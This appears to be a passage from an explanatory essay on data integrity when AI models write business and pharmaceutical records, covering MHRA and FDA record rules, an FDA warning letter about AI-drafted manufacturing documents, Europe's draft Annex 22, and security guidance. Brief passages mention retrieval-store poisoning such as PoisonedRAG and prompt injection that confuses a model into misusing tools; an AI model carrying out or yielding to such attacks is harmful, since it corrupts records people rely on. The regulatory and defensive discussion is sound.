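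The memo is only weakly attributable. The system lists its author as "purchasing assistant", which is close to a shared login, since any buyer can start the assistant and the model's supplier may replace it with a new version overnight. MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015) rules out any login that doesn't identify an individual user. The firm would have to log which buyer asked, which model version answered and which passages it read.

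The MHRA has a rule for people who write records on another's behalf, such as a colleague who takes notes for an operator working in sterile gloves. The record must name both people, and the operator should countersign it wherever possible. This rule fits less well when a buyer signs the assistant's memo, because the note-taker watched the work and the assistant has only read about it. The MHRA's approach to instruments, which attributes automatically generated data to the original source, fits better. Under that approach, the 76 in the memo would carry a reference to the scorecard row and to the clerk who filled it in.

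Legibility is easier to achieve. The MHRA takes the word to mean permanent as well, so nobody should be able to alter the memo without leaving a trace. Ordinary version control is enough for memos, but agent memory is more of a problem because an agent that rewrites its own notes destroys the earlier wording unless the software keeps it. A legible figure also needs its context. The FDA's example is the number 23, which is meaningless without its unit, and a delivery score likewise needs the period it covers.

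A model's memo is "contemporaneous" in a misleading sense. The software stamps it with the minute it was written, but the facts in it may be months old. A memo dated 3 March can be based on deliveries that ended in November, and next quarter's search may rank it above the scorecard because it looks newer. The firm would need to start dating each figure by its source as well as dating the memo.

A summary is not an original record. FDA accepts copies in place of originals if they preserve the full content and meaning, including the surrounding data, but a summary leaves things out by design. FDA gives the similar example of a laboratory spectrum, a graph that shows which substances a sample contains. A printout of only part of the graph may leave out a contaminant. The firm should therefore treat the memo as a derived document, keep the bids and delivery notes, and link every figure to them.

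Accuracy requires two separate checks. Software can confirm that the memo's 76 matches the scorecard and that 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 76 + 0.2 × 72 equals 82.2, which catches a model's reading and arithmetic errors. This memo passes that check, but someone has to compare the scorecard with the delivery notes to find that the figure should be 67. In a drug laboratory, a second person must do this kind of work on every record behind a batch. A purchasing department probably has enough staff to do it only when a clerk enters a score, or for awards that a few points would reverse.

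### Language models in drug factories

In April 2026 the FDA applied its existing rules to a company that had used AI to write its records. According to the warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the small Michigan maker of homeopathic products told inspectors that it had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the official instructions for making each product. The company had not properly reviewed these documents. It had also never validated its manufacturing process, meaning it had not shown that the process reliably yields a sound product. The company said it didn't know validation was legally required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

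Researchers on automation bias would call this an error of omission, a type that trials of human checking mostly neglect. Reading the agent's documents more closely would not have revealed the missing requirement, because the reviewer also has to know what should be there. The company had more serious problems than its use of AI. Inspectors saw insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. FDA did not forbid the company to use AI, but if production resumes, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear whatever an AI agent produces for the factory's compliance work. Existing regulations already made the quality unit responsible for approving such documents, so FDA needed no new rule.

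European regulators have proposed stricter rules. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates coordinate their standards, began consulting on *Annex 22*, a new annex on AI to the rules on making medicines. The draft covers only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning good manufacturing practice applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

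The draft therefore gives data integrity the same standing as patient safety, which determines much of what a language model may do. The draft would exclude a model that writes into a batch record, because that directly affects data integrity. It would allow a model that drafts training slides, provided that qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose. If the purchasing firm adopted the same rule, the assistant could draft a letter to Birch but not enter Birch's delivery score.

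The drafters exclude language models because the models may answer the same question differently each time, so a test of one answer tells a company less about the next. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, as the ranking based on the 76 would be. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes such a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client's AI tool rated the risk of incidents in its factories, and the quality team approved each rating. A review of several months' ratings showed that one site never got a "high", though some of its incidents should have. The site did packaging, but the tool had been trained on data from a factory that makes sterile products. It rated events low when it didn't find words from its training data. Bhandari sells advice on such matters and doesn't name the client, but the mechanism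 is believable. The same could happen in purchasing, where a buyer who approves memos one at a time may never notice a pattern that a table of a year's awards by supplier would show.

Two other requirements in the draft are unusual and would be demanding for an office. A company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person checks its output must describe that person's responsibility, keep records of the checking and monitor how consistently the person performs, as it would for any manual task. The managers who caught about 44% of the errors planted in their documents might not meet that standard. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how good that process was, and few purchasing departments could say how often their buyers chose the wrong supplier before they had the assistant.

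The exclusion of language models may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to Bhandari. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports in *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* (2026) that the responses suggested support for possibly allowing generative AI. At the workshop, on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent invented data, how much human oversight a company still needs with guardrails in place, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that the regulators have finished reviewing the comments.

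In February 2026 EMA expected a final text of Annex 22 by the end of the year, but the *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting of European medicines regulators give early 2027. Until then Annex 22 is a draft and is not binding. The drafts that accompany it don't depend on what is decided about language models. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes a revised chapter on documentation and a revised annex on computer systems. The revised chapter requires records in any form, including audio and video, to stay complete and readable throughout their life, and the revised annex strengthens controls on audit trails.

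### What general authorities recommend

Integrity has a less settled place in guidance written for every sector. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. Against generative AI, the aims are to break availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse, such as getting a model to produce harmful material. NIST doesn't rank them. It lists poisoning the store that a retrieval system searches among the integrity attacks, with PoisonedRAG as an example. The document provides a shared vocabulary and a survey of defences and their limits, but sets no requirements. It also covers only attacks, so it leaves out mistakes such as a clerk's. The definition of integrity in FIPS 199 left room for those because it refers to improper changes.

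The joint guidance *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, comes closer to putting integrity first. It came from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, with their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies present data security as a condition for accurate and trustworthy AI results, which makes integrity the purpose of the exercise. Of their ten recommended practices, the first three protect integrity:

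- Obtain data from reliable sources and keep a record of its provenance.
- Use checksums, which are short codes that change when a file changes, to detect alterations in storage and in transit.
- Have people sign revisions digitally, so that others can verify who made them.

Access controls, encryption, privacy techniques and secure deletion come later in the list. The agencies don't describe the order as a ranking, and their advice is not binding.

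These practices would help the purchasing firm against a stolen login or a file altered in transit, but not against the mistyped score, because the clerk would sign it. The agencies do list inaccurate information and duplicated records among the risks to data. Drug regulators also ask for a log and a second person to read it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is mainly concerned with limiting damage. Its December 2025 post on prompt injection, by David C, doesn't rank the three aims. The post advises developers to treat a language model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and so to use ordinary software to restrict what the model can do. It also advises them to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls and to watch for failed calls, which may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, the post suggests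 that it may be a bad use for a language model. For certain uses this is close to Annex 22's conclusion, but the NCSC leaves the decision to each organisation.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force across sectors. It requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The system must withstand errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings as well as attacks, so the article covers mistakes that the security agencies mostly leave out. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs become later inputs, a problem similar to that of the assistant that reads its own memos.

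The article lists attacks on confidentiality alongside poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It requires measures against all of them where appropriate, and doesn't rank integrity above confidentiality. But accuracy comes first in its title, and most of its detailed duties concern whether the system gives correct answers.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU planned to apply most of them from August 2026 but postponed them. *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), by the vendor IntuitionLabs, gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

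The purchasing assistant would probably never come under Article 15, because ranking valve suppliers is not on the list of sensitive uses. Ranking job applicants is on the list, so a firm that used its assistant for that would also have to ensure under Article 26 that the files it supplies are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. An applicant's record with one mistyped exam grade could meet both conditions.
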